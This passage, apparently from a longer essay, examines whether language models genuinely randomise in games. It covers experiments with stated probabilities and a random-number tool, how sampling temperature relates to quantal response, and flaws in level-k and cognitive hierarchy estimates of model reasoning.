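A player can miss the equilibrium because she chooses the wrong probabilities or because she can't randomize according to the right ones. To separate these causes, Foster used a second task with no game, in which the prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. He tested nine probabilities: 1%, 10%, 25%, 1/3, 50%, 2/3, 75%, 90% and 99%.

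Nothing about sampling makes this impossible. When a model answers immediately, its answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the chance of a letter depends on the gap between the two letters' scores. To choose A with probability π, the model needs

z(A) − z(B) = log [π / (1 − π)]

which is −1.10 for a probability of 25% and −4.60 for 1%. The instruction only has to produce the right gap.

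The models did not reliably choose between two letters with the probabilities they were given. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma's immediate answers never included the less likely letter in 23,040 draws over several temperatures. Nemotron tended to choose the letter that the instruction mentioned first, and did so in 56% of draws even when that letter's stated probability was 1%. When told to choose evenly, Qwen picked the first-mentioned letter 66.5% of the time, Gemma 75.2% and Nemotron 81%.

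Reasoning made the answers more predictable. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma and Qwen each gave the more likely letter in all 3,840 draws, and Haiku and Gemini each did so in all 960. Luna gave the less likely letter 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. Qwen's average error over the nine probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. A player who always gave the more likely letter, and split evenly when the probabilities were equal, would have an average error of 15.4 points. People who face such probabilities tend instead to match their choices to the frequencies.

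In about 65% of Gemma's traces, a keyword search found wording that described the outcome of an imagined draw, such as a coin that "landed on" one side. When the probabilities were unequal, though, Gemma always answered with the more likely letter. In 88% of Nemotron's traces, the search found a statement that the model can't produce a random outcome.

According to Foster, studies by Van Koevering and Kleinberg in 2024, Yang and Zhang in 2025, and Jang, Lee and Kim in 2026 also found that language models asked to sample from a stated distribution return its most likely value. He also cites a study by Silva in which models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and of rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of randomness. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tries to reduce bias in coin flips with a verbal form of rejection sampling,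 which proposes outcomes and discards some so that the rest have the right frequencies. *Sample What You Say* (2026) aims to align models so that they sample the distributions they state. A model trained this way might behave quite differently from the six in Foster's experiment.

### What past choices and a random-number tool change

A model in a fresh session has no record of its earlier choices, so it can't correct for choosing A too often. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row, with its earlier choices listed in the prompt. When the stated probability was one half, the list led five of the six models to choose A between 49% and 55% of the time. Luna had chosen A 94% of the time in the same sequences without the list.

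The models reached these shares by alternating between the letters. The five switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, where a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, although independent choices would produce that in only about 12. When the stated probability of a letter was one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent choices would again do so in about 12. Qwen also matched its counts to the stated probabilities in this way, but the other four mostly kept giving the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. An opponent who saw the sequences could predict most of the next choices.

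In a separate treatment, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1 before answering. The tool returned only the number, so each model had to decide whether to request one and how to use it. In the stated-probability task, they requested one almost every time and nearly always applied a correct rule, such as choosing the letter if the number was below its probability. The table gives average errors in percentage points, all from runs with reasoning. The last column gives the sampling error expected from a player who mixed perfectly, with the value for the task first and the value for the game second.

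| Model | Stated task, no tool | Stated task, tool | Game, no tool | Game, tool | Perfect mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
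| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 1.3 / 1.0 |

With the tool, all six models could act with a given probability about as accurately as a perfect randomiser, so the remaining errors in the game must come mostly from choosing the wrong mix or choosing not to mix. Gemma requested a number from the tool in 98% of its game decisions at k = 2, where it had no other basis for choosing, but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8. Nemotron requested one in 94% of decisions at the higher multipliers and still played Left about a third of the time as Column, well above the equilibrium share. Some of the improvement may also come from the prompt paragraph that offered the tool, since it introduces the idea of randomising.

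How much a player loses by being predictable depends on what the opponent knows. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* models this by giving each player a private estimate of the chance that the opponent has found out her mixed strategy. Against a language model that chance could be high, because anyone with access to the same model can sample it. Foster imitated such an opponent by using half of the draws for each prompt to pick a best response and the other half to measure its payoff. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the gain was about 4% to 14% against four of the models and too small to detect against Haiku and Luna.

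### People's averages can mislead too

In experiments, people also mix poorly even when their average move frequencies look right. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, had subjects repeatedly play a simple zero-sum game, where minimax theory and Nash equilibrium make the same prediction. The average frequencies of the moves were almost exactly as predicted, but the variation between subjects didn't fit. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier choices. Several players also reacted to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal saw no sign that experience brought the players closer to the theory.

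Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, tried to find the source of the failure in O'Neill's game. He introduced a new way to elicit people's mixed strategies, which showed what players intended as well as what they did. Their choices still didn't match minimax play.

Professional athletes play closer to what the theory predicts. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that footballers taking penalties won equally often with each of their options and that their choices were independent of one another. In tennis, *Nash at Wimbledon* reports that women's serves fit the theory somewhat less well than men's, but far better than the play of laboratory subjects, including O'Neill's.

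The same test of independence shouldn't be applied to draws from fresh sessions, because a language model that can't see its earlier choices passes automatically. The test is demanding for people because they remember what they did last time and have to avoid reacting to it. The comparable test for a model is the one with the list of past choices, where all six models showed patterns that independent choices wouldn't produce.

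### When is variation across draws a strategy?

If a mixed strategy means deliberate randomising, a player's answers to the same prompt must vary, in proportions that match the probabilities it worked out or was given. Haiku with the random-number tool comes close to this. It requested a number in 2,139 of 2,160 game decisions. As Column, it played Left in 28.3% of draws at k = 4 (equilibrium 25%) and 10.6% at k = 8 (equilibrium 12.5%), and as Row it stayed at 50% and 55%. None of the six models managed this without the tool.

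Harsanyi's account requires only that the opponent can't see what the choice depends on. Gemma's habit of taking the first option at k = 2 would then count as a mixed strategy against an opponent who doesn't know the order in which the options are listed. An opponent who has read the prompt would face a pure strategy and could easily beat it.

Foster's results make it unlikely that a language model without a random-number tool is randomising deliberately when its answers vary in the 11-20 game or the beauty contest. They don't rule it out, because his games had only two actions and a model might behave differently with ten. If the model isn't randomising deliberately, the variation must come from token sampling.

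## Is sampling temperature the same as noise in human decisions?

A language model that isn't randomising on purpose can still give different answers to the same prompt, because the software picks each token at random. On the noisy-player reading, this variation is like the noise in human decisions, and changing the temperature changes how noisy the player is. This is correct only if the token scores depend on expected payoffs in a particular way.

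### Two formulas with the same shape

For a one-token answer a with score z(a) and expected payoff U(a), the sampling formula gives

P(a) = exp(z(a) / T) / Σ_b exp(z(b) / T)

and the logit formula gives

P(a) = exp(lambda · U(a)) / Σ_b exp(lambda · U(b))

To find out when these agree, divide the probability of one answer by the probability of another, which cancels the sums, and take logarithms. The two formulas give the same probabilities if, for every pair of answers a and b,

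(z(a) − z(b)) / T = lambda · (U(a) − U(b))

This requires the scores to lie on a straight line when plotted against the payoffs:

z(a) = c · U(a) + constant, and then lambda = c / T.

The researcher sets the temperature T, while c depends on the language model and the prompt. If the condition holds, a study that sampled a model at T = 0.5 would report twice the lambda of a study that sampled the same model at T = 1, so the number to compare between studies is lambda × T.

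Game theorists borrowed the term "temperature" from physics. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026), which does not involve language models, gives each player a temperature that sets how rational she is. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) connects this use to a language model's sampling temperature by assuming that the model's scores are proportional to expected payoffs. But a language model learns its scores largely by predicting text, which does not guarantee that they are proportional to payoffs.

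A single game with two actions can't test the assumption. Two points always lie on a line, so some value of c fits as long as the payoffs differ (though c may be negative). The assumption can be tested only when there are three or more actions, or when c has to stay the same across prompts.

Scores can also depend on things that have nothing to do with payoffs. The letters and their order moved Nemotron's share of Top between 27.5% and 80% in *Do Language Models Mix?*, which at a temperature of 1 corresponds to score gaps between Top and Bottom of −0.97 and +1.39. A more realistic formula is therefore

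z(a) = c · U(a) + b(a) + constant

where b(a) is a bias towards or against an answer because of its label or position. Dividing by T magnifies or shrinks the bias along with the payoff term. As the temperature falls towards zero, the language model settles on the answer with the highest score, which may not be the answer with the highest payoff. A logit player whose lambda rises settles on the highest payoff. (People also respond to labels and positions, so a logit model without a bias term can be wrong about them too.)

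### How temperature changes an estimated level

In an invented example, a language model plays the 11-20 game and answers immediately with one token. At temperature T = 1, it answers 19 in 70% of draws, 18 in 20% and 17 in 10%, which correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3. Dividing every token's score by T has the same effect as raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.54, so the share of level 1 rises to 0.49 / 0.54 = 91%.

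| Temperature | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Mean level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 91 | 7 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 52 | 28 | 20 | 1.67 |

The mean level rises by half between the first row and the last, although the model's weights don't change. A researcher who treated the mean level as a measure of ability would conclude that the model reasons more deeply at a higher temperature. Whether the mean level rises or falls with temperature depends on which answer is the most common. If the shares at T = 1 were 10%, 20% and 70% instead, the mean level would be 2.89 at T = 0.5, 2.60 at T = 1 and 2.33 at T = 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the mean level approaches the level of the most common answer.

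A noisy player with fixed beliefs would produce the same three rows if her lambda halved from one row to the next. This match is weak evidence that the language model is such a player, because the sampling formula guarantees the pattern whatever the scores represent. Comparing the scores with the payoffs is a better test if the researcher fixes the payoffs in advance. Against the students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, asking for 19, 18 and 17 pays an expected 20.2, 20.4 and 23 shekels. These payoffs rise as the request drops from 19 to 17, but the scores in the example fall, so no positive c connects them. As with the earlier histograms, a noisy player with mistaken beliefs about the students could still have produced the shares.

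### Why a reasoning trace breaks the link

When a model writes a reasoning trace before answering, temperature affects every token of the trace, and the final answer mostly follows from the trace. Because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each token, the rule of raising the final shares to the power 1/T no longer applies. Changing the temperature can even change how the answers rank by frequency.

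Suppose a language model's reasoning trace can open in one of three ways, again with invented numbers. With probability 40%, it opens with the assumption that the other players choose at random, and the model answers 33 in the beauty contest. With probability 30%, it opens with a remark that the others are clever, and with probability 30%, with a remark that they have probably played before. Both of these openings lead to an answer of 22.

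| Temperature | Answer 33 (%) | Answer 22 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 53 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 |

The answer 22 is more common than 33 at T = 1, but it becomes rarer as the temperature falls. Below a temperature of about 0.42, it is less common than 33, because 33 has the most likely single opening even though 22 has more openings in total. No logit player with fixed payoffs and lambda = c / T behaves like this. Such a player would choose 22 more often as lambda rose if 22 had the higher payoff, and would never choose it more often than 33 if it had the lower payoff.

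The openings in this example are single choices, whereas a real trace contains hundreds or thousands of tokens. Temperature changes how often the model reaches a particular argument in the trace, such as Gemma's about joint earnings in matching pennies. The effect on the final answer could be in either direction, so a researcher has to measure it by running the same prompt at several temperatures. This isn't always possible. Foster ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default temperature because the paid service didn't accept a setting, and he varied the temperature only for open-weight models that answered immediately. Answers that take several tokens without any reasoning, such as 33.3, raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

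### Does fitted lambda follow the temperature?

Huang and colleagues tested the connection with a task psychologists have long used to study how people update their beliefs. Two boxes contain red and blue balls in different proportions. Someone picks one of the boxes and draws a ball from it, and the player, who knows how likely each box was to be picked, has to say which box the ball came from. Suppose the boxes are equally likely to be picked, and 70% of the balls in the left box and 40% of those in the right box are red. If the ball is red, the probability that it came from the left box is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 64%.

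In the model, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the left box is correct with probability p, choosing it has an expected value of 2p − 1, and choosing the right box has an expected value of 1 − 2p. This task is a cleaner test than a game because there is no opponent, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the player's beliefs about one.

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 400 scenarios with different probabilities. They repeated each scenario 20 times at each of three temperatures and fitted a logit curve to the share of runs in which the model chose the left box.

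| Temperature | Fitted lambda |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | close to infinity |
| 0.5 | 13.25 |
| 1 | 8.93 |

Lambda falls as the temperature rises, and Huang and colleagues conclude that language models behave consistently with quantal response theory. Part of this result was almost certain in advance, because a model that tends to choose the likelier box will choose the other box more often when sampled at a higher temperature, which lowers the fitted lambda. The experiment does show that GPT-4o-mini's answers follow the correct probabilities closely in this task. The estimate at T = 0 suggests that its top answer was nearly always the likelier box.

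Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raised lambda, as expected, but only by a factor of about 1.5. If lambda were equal to c / T, it would have doubled. The increase may have been smaller because the gap between the two scores wasn't a fixed multiple of the payoff difference in every scenario. Any explanation the model wrote before naming a box would also disturb the relationship, for the reasons above.

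Huang and colleagues study this noise because a group can use it. A logit player errs more often when the options are close, so the share of a group that chooses an option reflects how strong the evidence is. In one of their theoretical examples, a perfectly rational expert earns 0.5 on average and a noisy one with a lambda of 2.5 earns 0.43. When a team's answers are combined perfectly, the rational team still earns 0.5 but the noisy team earns 0.51. In the experiments, they used repeated draws from GPT-4o-mini as the experts. A single answer was slightly better at a temperature of 0, while majority votes among three or five answers were better at higher temperatures. The draws were therefore useful as a group of voters even though they all came from one model.

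### What lambda measures in a signalling game

Games add the problem of working out what each action is worth to the player. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated lambda for several language models from games the models played against each other, always at a temperature of 1. They warn that the estimates reflect both the model's preferences and the sampling settings, and that separating the two would require access to the token scores.

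Like any lambda, the estimates also depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying lambda by the typical range of payoffs removes the units, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report this rescaled lambda, but it still depends on the sampling temperature. They dropped the comparison with human estimates that was in the first version of their paper.

In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's signalling game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold at which she challenges the other's claim. If she catches a bluff, she gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, she loses 2 points and the other player gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest.

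Estimates of lambda in this game ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. To test what lambda measures, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared ways of predicting choices they had left out of the fitting. A single bluffing rate for each model, which doesn't use the payoffs, predicted these choices at least as well as every version of quantal response equilibrium they tried. The bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. If the variation came from noise around expected payoffs, a formula that uses the payoffs should have predicted the choices better.

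That failure may be partly due to how Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated the payoffs. Their estimates of lambda still rely on a payoff formula from the first version of the paper, which doesn't match the rules the models played under. They disclose this and treat lambda as a summary of how strongly choices follow that formula, not as a measure of rationality.

The same models had an estimated lambda of 0 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A lambda of 0 would mean that the models chose at random, but they cooperated in roughly nine out of ten moves. The estimate was 0 because lambda could not go below zero and the assumed payoffs on average favoured defecting. A very consistent player can therefore have a lambda of 0 if the researcher is wrong about what the player is trying to achieve.

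The wording of the prompt also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini held a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time if the prompt told the game as a story, but 65% to 67% of the time if the prompt described the rules in formal or minimal terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% with all three prompts. The prompts also differed in other ways. Only the story used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the permitted claims more prominently. The payoffs and the temperature were the same in all three, so a lambda estimated for GPT-4o-mini from one prompt would not carry over to the others.

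Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to measure the effect of temperature by having Claude Haiku 4.5 play against itself. It bluffed in 57% of cases at a temperature of 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1. With ten games at each setting and standard errors of about five points, these rates show no clear pattern. An effect is also hard to detect when the rate is near one half. If the model had a 55% chance of bluffing in every decision at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature would raise that chance only to about 60%.

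Some of the apparent strategy in the first version of the paper came from the software that recorded the moves. Each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and Moonshot's reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often reached the limit before answering. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program recorded these missing answers as defections in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves, so the resulting lambda of 1.10 described the program's default choice. In the signalling game, the program filled in a claim of 1 for almost all of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the affected estimates, and the figures before this paragraph come from the corrected version.

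### What happens when the prizes grow tenfold?

If a player's lambda is fixed in dollars, larger prizes should make her choices sharper. Suppose she picks the better of two actions 60% of the time when the prizes are around $10. Her log-odds of picking it are log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Multiplying every prize by ten multiplies the payoff difference by ten, so her log-odds rise to 4.05 and she picks the better action 98% of the time. At $1,000 she would almost never pick the worse action.

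Foster's base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000 allow this comparison. With the multiplier and prompt variant held fixed, a tenfold increase in the prize moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points, in either role and at any of the temperatures he kept. Larger prizes also did not bring play closer to equilibrium, although quantal response equilibrium with a fixed lambda predicts that they would. For the formula to hold, c would have to fall by the same factor as the prizes rise, so that the scores depend on relative payoffs rather than dollar amounts.

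Particular amounts still mattered in some cases. When Gemma answered immediately as Column at k = 8, it chose Left in 21% of draws at $10, 40% at $100 and 25% at $1,000. GPT-6 Luna showed a similar peak at $100 when it reasoned first (17.5%, 32.5% and 19.2%). Because the shares rise and then fall as the amount grows, Foster concludes that the amount works like a label rather than an incentive.

This result doesn't distinguish language models from people. In a 2000 experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, which Foster cites, payoff size also had little systematic effect on how people played similar games. It is therefore doubtful that a lambda measured in dollars is constant for either. The stakes also differed, because the prizes in Foster's prompts were hypothetical. In lottery experiments by Holt and Laury, which Foster also cites, people became more risk-averse when real prizes grew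 but not when hypothetical ones did.

### Variation that remains at low temperatures

Foster also ran the three open-weight models at several temperatures, having them answer immediately with a single token. He raised the temperature in steps and stopped when fewer than 95% of the replies were valid. The table compares the lowest temperature with the highest one he kept for each model. The third column gives the average share of the less common answer to a prompt, and the fourth gives the number of prompts, out of 216, for which at least 95% of the answers were the same.

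| Model | Temperature | Less common answer (%) | Nearly constant prompts | Top as Row, k = 8 (%) | Left as Column, k = 8 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3 | 122 | 76.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4 | 2 | 65.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 201 | 97.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 152 | 96.5 | 31.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 75 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1 | 36.1 | 0 | 55.4 | 53.7 |

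Answers to the same prompt varied more at higher temperatures, as the sampling formula predicts. Qwen gave nearly constant answers to more than half of the prompts at a temperature of 0.25, but to only two at 1.25. The shares across all prompts changed much less, moving towards one half as the temperature rose. For Gemma as Column, this took the share further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

The same limits appear in the task with stated probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points, because its answers became less extreme, but changed Gemma's error by less than one point. Changing the temperature multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so it can't correct gaps whose relative sizes are wrong.

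Most of the remaining variation in Gemma's play as Column must have come from differences between prompts, with some producing Left and others Right. At a temperature of 0.25, it chose Left in 28% of draws overall, yet it answered most prompts the same way nearly every time. Even at a temperature of 1, with the prize at $100, its share of Left ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% depending on the letters used as labels and their order. A logit player with fixed beliefs and a high lambda would have chosen the same action under every label. At a temperature of zero, Gemma's answers to a single prompt would not vary, but a researcher who rotated the labels would still see a mixture of Left and Right.

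## What happens when one model's answers are fitted as a population of levels?

If a model's answer depends on labels and on which argument comes up in a reasoning trace, differences between draws may not be differences in reasoning level. Researchers often treat them as if they were, and Kader and Lee describe the method in most detail. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and three models trained to reason before answering: o1-preview (o1 below), Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The newest dates from May 2025, so the results are dated, but the problems with the method would affect a current model too.

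### How the fit works

In Kader and Lee's main beauty contest, the prompt tells the model to act as a human decision maker who plays against ten other people. The target is two thirds of the average. Their level-k fit allows six kinds of player. A level-0 player picks each whole number from 0 to 100 with probability 1/101. Players at levels 1 to 4 aim for 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9, and the last kind aims for the equilibrium of 0. Everyone above level 0 also makes a random error. The probability of a guess Y is then

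Pr(Y) = s(0) / 101 + Σ s(k) · h(Y − g(k))

where s(k) is the share of players of kind k, g(k) is the number they aim for, and h is the probability of an error of that size. A computer searches for the shares and the error size that make the 100 draws most likely. A draw of 23 mostly raises the share of level 2, because a level-2 player reaches it with an error of only 0.8.

The cognitive hierarchy fit uses the same formula, but tau determines both the shares and the guesses, which makes the fit much less flexible. A Poisson distribution has at most 27% of players at level 2, so the fit can't describe a model that always gives a level-2 answer.

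### The beauty contest estimates

The table gives Kader and Lee's estimates of tau for the main contest and for three variations. They calculated the 95% intervals by picking answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and estimating tau again for each new sample.

| Player | Main contest (95% interval) | Target 1/2 | Target 4/3 | Two players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 (2.23 to 2.46) | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
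| o1 | 4.42 (4.00 to 4.77) | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 (2.87 to 2.87) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 (0.00 to 4.23) | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.91) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 (2.39 to 2.72) | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| Human subjects | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.09) | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

On the population reading, o1 behaves like a group of people who take 4.42 steps on average. That figure overstates the depth of reasoning, because at this tau cognitive hierarchy players at levels 2, 3 and 4 guess 24.3, 19.1 and 16.0, which a level-k analysis would place between levels 1 and 3. When Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of o1 play ten rounds, the average first guess was at about level 2. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.42 also puts 45% of players above level 4, and the fit treats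 all of them as a single type that aims for 0.

If o1 is instead one noisy player, it usually takes about two steps of reasoning and sometimes fewer or more. If it is playing a mixed strategy, the histogram of its answers is that strategy, and there is no level to report.

The human tau estimate of 0.00 is hard to believe. It implies that everyone picked at random, but Nagel's subjects averaged 36.7, well below the 50 expected from random picks. Camerer and colleagues' method of matching the average guess gives a tau of about 1.1, and Kader and Lee's own level-k fit found people at levels 1 and 2. So their estimate of tau can be badly wrong even when the guesses come from a population.

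### What the intervals show

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval has zero width because almost every resample gave the same tau. This would happen if nearly all the draws were the same number, since resampling identical answers changes nothing. The level-k fit placed the model at level 2, which is consistent with this. It is simpler to treat such draws as coming from one player, either a level-2 player with very little noise or one whose mixed strategy puts almost all its weight on one guess. The Poisson population with a mean of 2.87 has only 23% of its players at level 2, so the fit includes a spread of levels that the draws may not contain.

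Rounding may also partly explain the zero width. The value 2.87 recurs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the target is two thirds of the median instead of the average, and 2.46 recurs for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in both versions and for people in the median version. A level-4 player's guess falls smoothly as tau rises, but the answers are whole numbers. The rounded guess drops from 20 to 19 at a tau of 2.46 and from 19 to 18 at 2.87. If the fit uses rounded guesses, its likelihood jumps at these points, and the estimate can stay there even when the draws vary a little.

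Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking's estimated tau is 4.00, but some resamples of the same draws gave a tau of about 0. This wide interval is probably a sign that the Poisson model fits these draws badly, not that Claude sometimes guesses and sometimes reasons deeply. At a tau of 0, every whole number from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101, so the log-likelihood of 100 draws is −461.5 whatever the answers are. A resample can therefore give a tau of about 0 only if every higher tau fits worse than pure guessing, or if the computer's search stopped in the wrong place. The level-k fit, which can give each level any share, put Claude among the deepest reasoners. A single player with one stable distribution over guesses could produce the same interval.

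None of these intervals covers a change of prompt. They describe the luck of drawing these 100 answers to this question, and the estimates in the other columns of the table often lie far outside them. If tau measured a lasting mixture of levels inside a model, o1's mixture would have to change from a mean of 4.42 to 0.95 when the target becomes four thirds of the average. Kader and Lee suggest that the models learned mainly from versions in which the numbers go down, while in this version they go up towards 100. (The human estimates also change between versions, although those come from different groups of people.)

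o1's estimated tau of 7.09 in the two-player contest has a simpler explanation than seven steps of reasoning. With two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so a player who notices this can choose 0 without considering the other player's reasoning. Kader and Lee describe o1's play here as almost fully rational. Answers concentrated near 0 produce a very high tau whether the player reasoned through many steps or noticed that the lower number wins.

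Changing the temperature affected the estimates much less than changing the game did. At 0.25 and 0.75, the estimates stayed close to those at the baseline of 0.5, although the most common answers became more common at 0.25. One would expect this if one answer already dominated at 0.5. Kader and Lee could not vary o1's temperature.

### Two peaks and a low tau in the 11-20 game

For the 11-20 game, Kader and Lee replaced the random errors with a separate kind of player who picks each of the ten requests with probability 10%. The other players, at levels 0 to 4, make exactly the request their level predicts. They also ran a version in which asking for 20 pays 20 and every other request pays 17 plus the usual bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing extra.

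| Player | Tau, ordinary game | Tau, costless version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| o1 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Students | 3.14 | 2.45 |

A single tau can be misleading, as the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking show. In the ordinary game, the level-k fit placed the model at levels similar to or higher than those of the students, who were mostly at levels 2 and 3, but its tau was 1.00 and theirs was 3.14. In the costless version, most of its answers moved to level 1 and the high-level answers largely disappeared, but its tau rose to 1.89. The level-k shares suggest that the model reasoned less deeply in the costless version, while tau suggests the opposite.

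Kader and Lee attribute this to the shape of the histogram. In the ordinary game, Gemini's answers had more than one peak, while a Poisson distribution has only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asks for 19 in 60 draws and for 16 in 40. If the share at each level is fitted freely, 60% of the population is at level 1 and 40% at level 4, for a mean level of 2.2. A Poisson distribution with that mean would put 27% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, although no draws are at those levels. Also, under Kader and Lee's version of the cognitive hierarchy, no player up to level 4 asks for 16 unless tau is above 6. The 40 draws at 16 therefore count as random choices and do not raise the estimate of tau.

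Another weakness of that version is Kader and Lee's averaging rule, in which each player takes the average request of the lower levels, rounds it, and asks for one less. The average matters in the beauty contest, but in the 11-20 game a player earns the bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other player. If half of the others ask for 20 and half for 18, the average is 19, so the rule gives 18. But nobody asks for 19, so 18 never earns the bonus, whereas 19 earns it half the time. The rule probably helps to explain why Kader and Lee's tau for the students in the ordinary game is 3.14, while Arad and Rubinstein estimated 2.36 from the same choices. With the averaging rule and a tau of 3.14, level-3 players ask for 18 and only level-4 players ask for 17, the students' most common request. In Arad and Rubinstein's fit, level-3 players already ask for 17.

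Since Kader and Lee leave out the mixed equilibrium, their fit has no category for a player who uses it. Such a player would look strange in their results. She asks for 15 in 25% of draws, which the fit can explain only by random choice. The random player spreads her requests evenly, so the fit has to compromise, and the best compromise is

- 50% random players
- 0% at level 0
- 5% at level 1
- 10% at level 2
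- 15% at level 3
- 20% at level 4.

Half of a perfect equilibrium player's draws would thus count as random. Kader and Lee report surprisingly high levels of random or level-0 play by o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. Equilibrium mixing could explain this, though almost certainly not for o1, because its requests were generally higher than the students' and equilibrium requests are lower. A more likely one-player account is that o1 often took the sure 20 and undercut only some of the time. A cautious player might do that after working out several steps of reasoning, and each request for 20 would still count as level 0.

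### Turning an average guess into one depth

Some studies skip the histogram and convert the average guess into a level. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, used the formula

depth = log(average guess / 50) / log(target fraction)

which solves 50 × fraction^k = average guess for k. With a target of two thirds, the average of 35.1 among laboratory subjects gives a depth of 0.87, and an average of 17.2 among game theorists gives 2.63. GPT-4 had a depth of 0.25 when it answered directly.

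The formula treats a group as one player, which distorts the result when the group is mixed. Suppose half of the guesses are 50 (level 0) and half are 22.2 (level 2). The mean level is 1.0, but the formula converts the average guess, 36.1, to a depth of 0.80.

| Guesses | Mean level | Average guess | Depth from the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 33.3 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 1.00 |
| half 50, half 22.2 | 1.0 | 36.1 | 0.80 |
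| half 50, half 9.9 | 2.0 | 29.9 | 1.26 |

For a population of level-k players without noise, the error always makes the estimated depth too low. Each further step lowers the guess by less than the step before, so shallow players raise the average more than deep players lower it. A few very high guesses can also lower the estimate a lot. If nine draws are 22.2 and one is 100, the average is 30 and the estimated depth is 1.26, although nine of the ten draws are at level 2.

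Converting every guess separately and averaging the results would fix this for a population but introduce an error for one noisy player. For example, a level-2 player might aim for 22.2 and miss by 10 in either direction equally often. Her average guess is still 22.2, so the formula correctly gives 2.0. Converting her guesses of 12.2 and 32.2 separately gives 3.47 and 1.08, which average 2.28. Whether to average or convert first therefore depends on whether the guesses come from one player or a population, and we can't tell which from the histogram alone.

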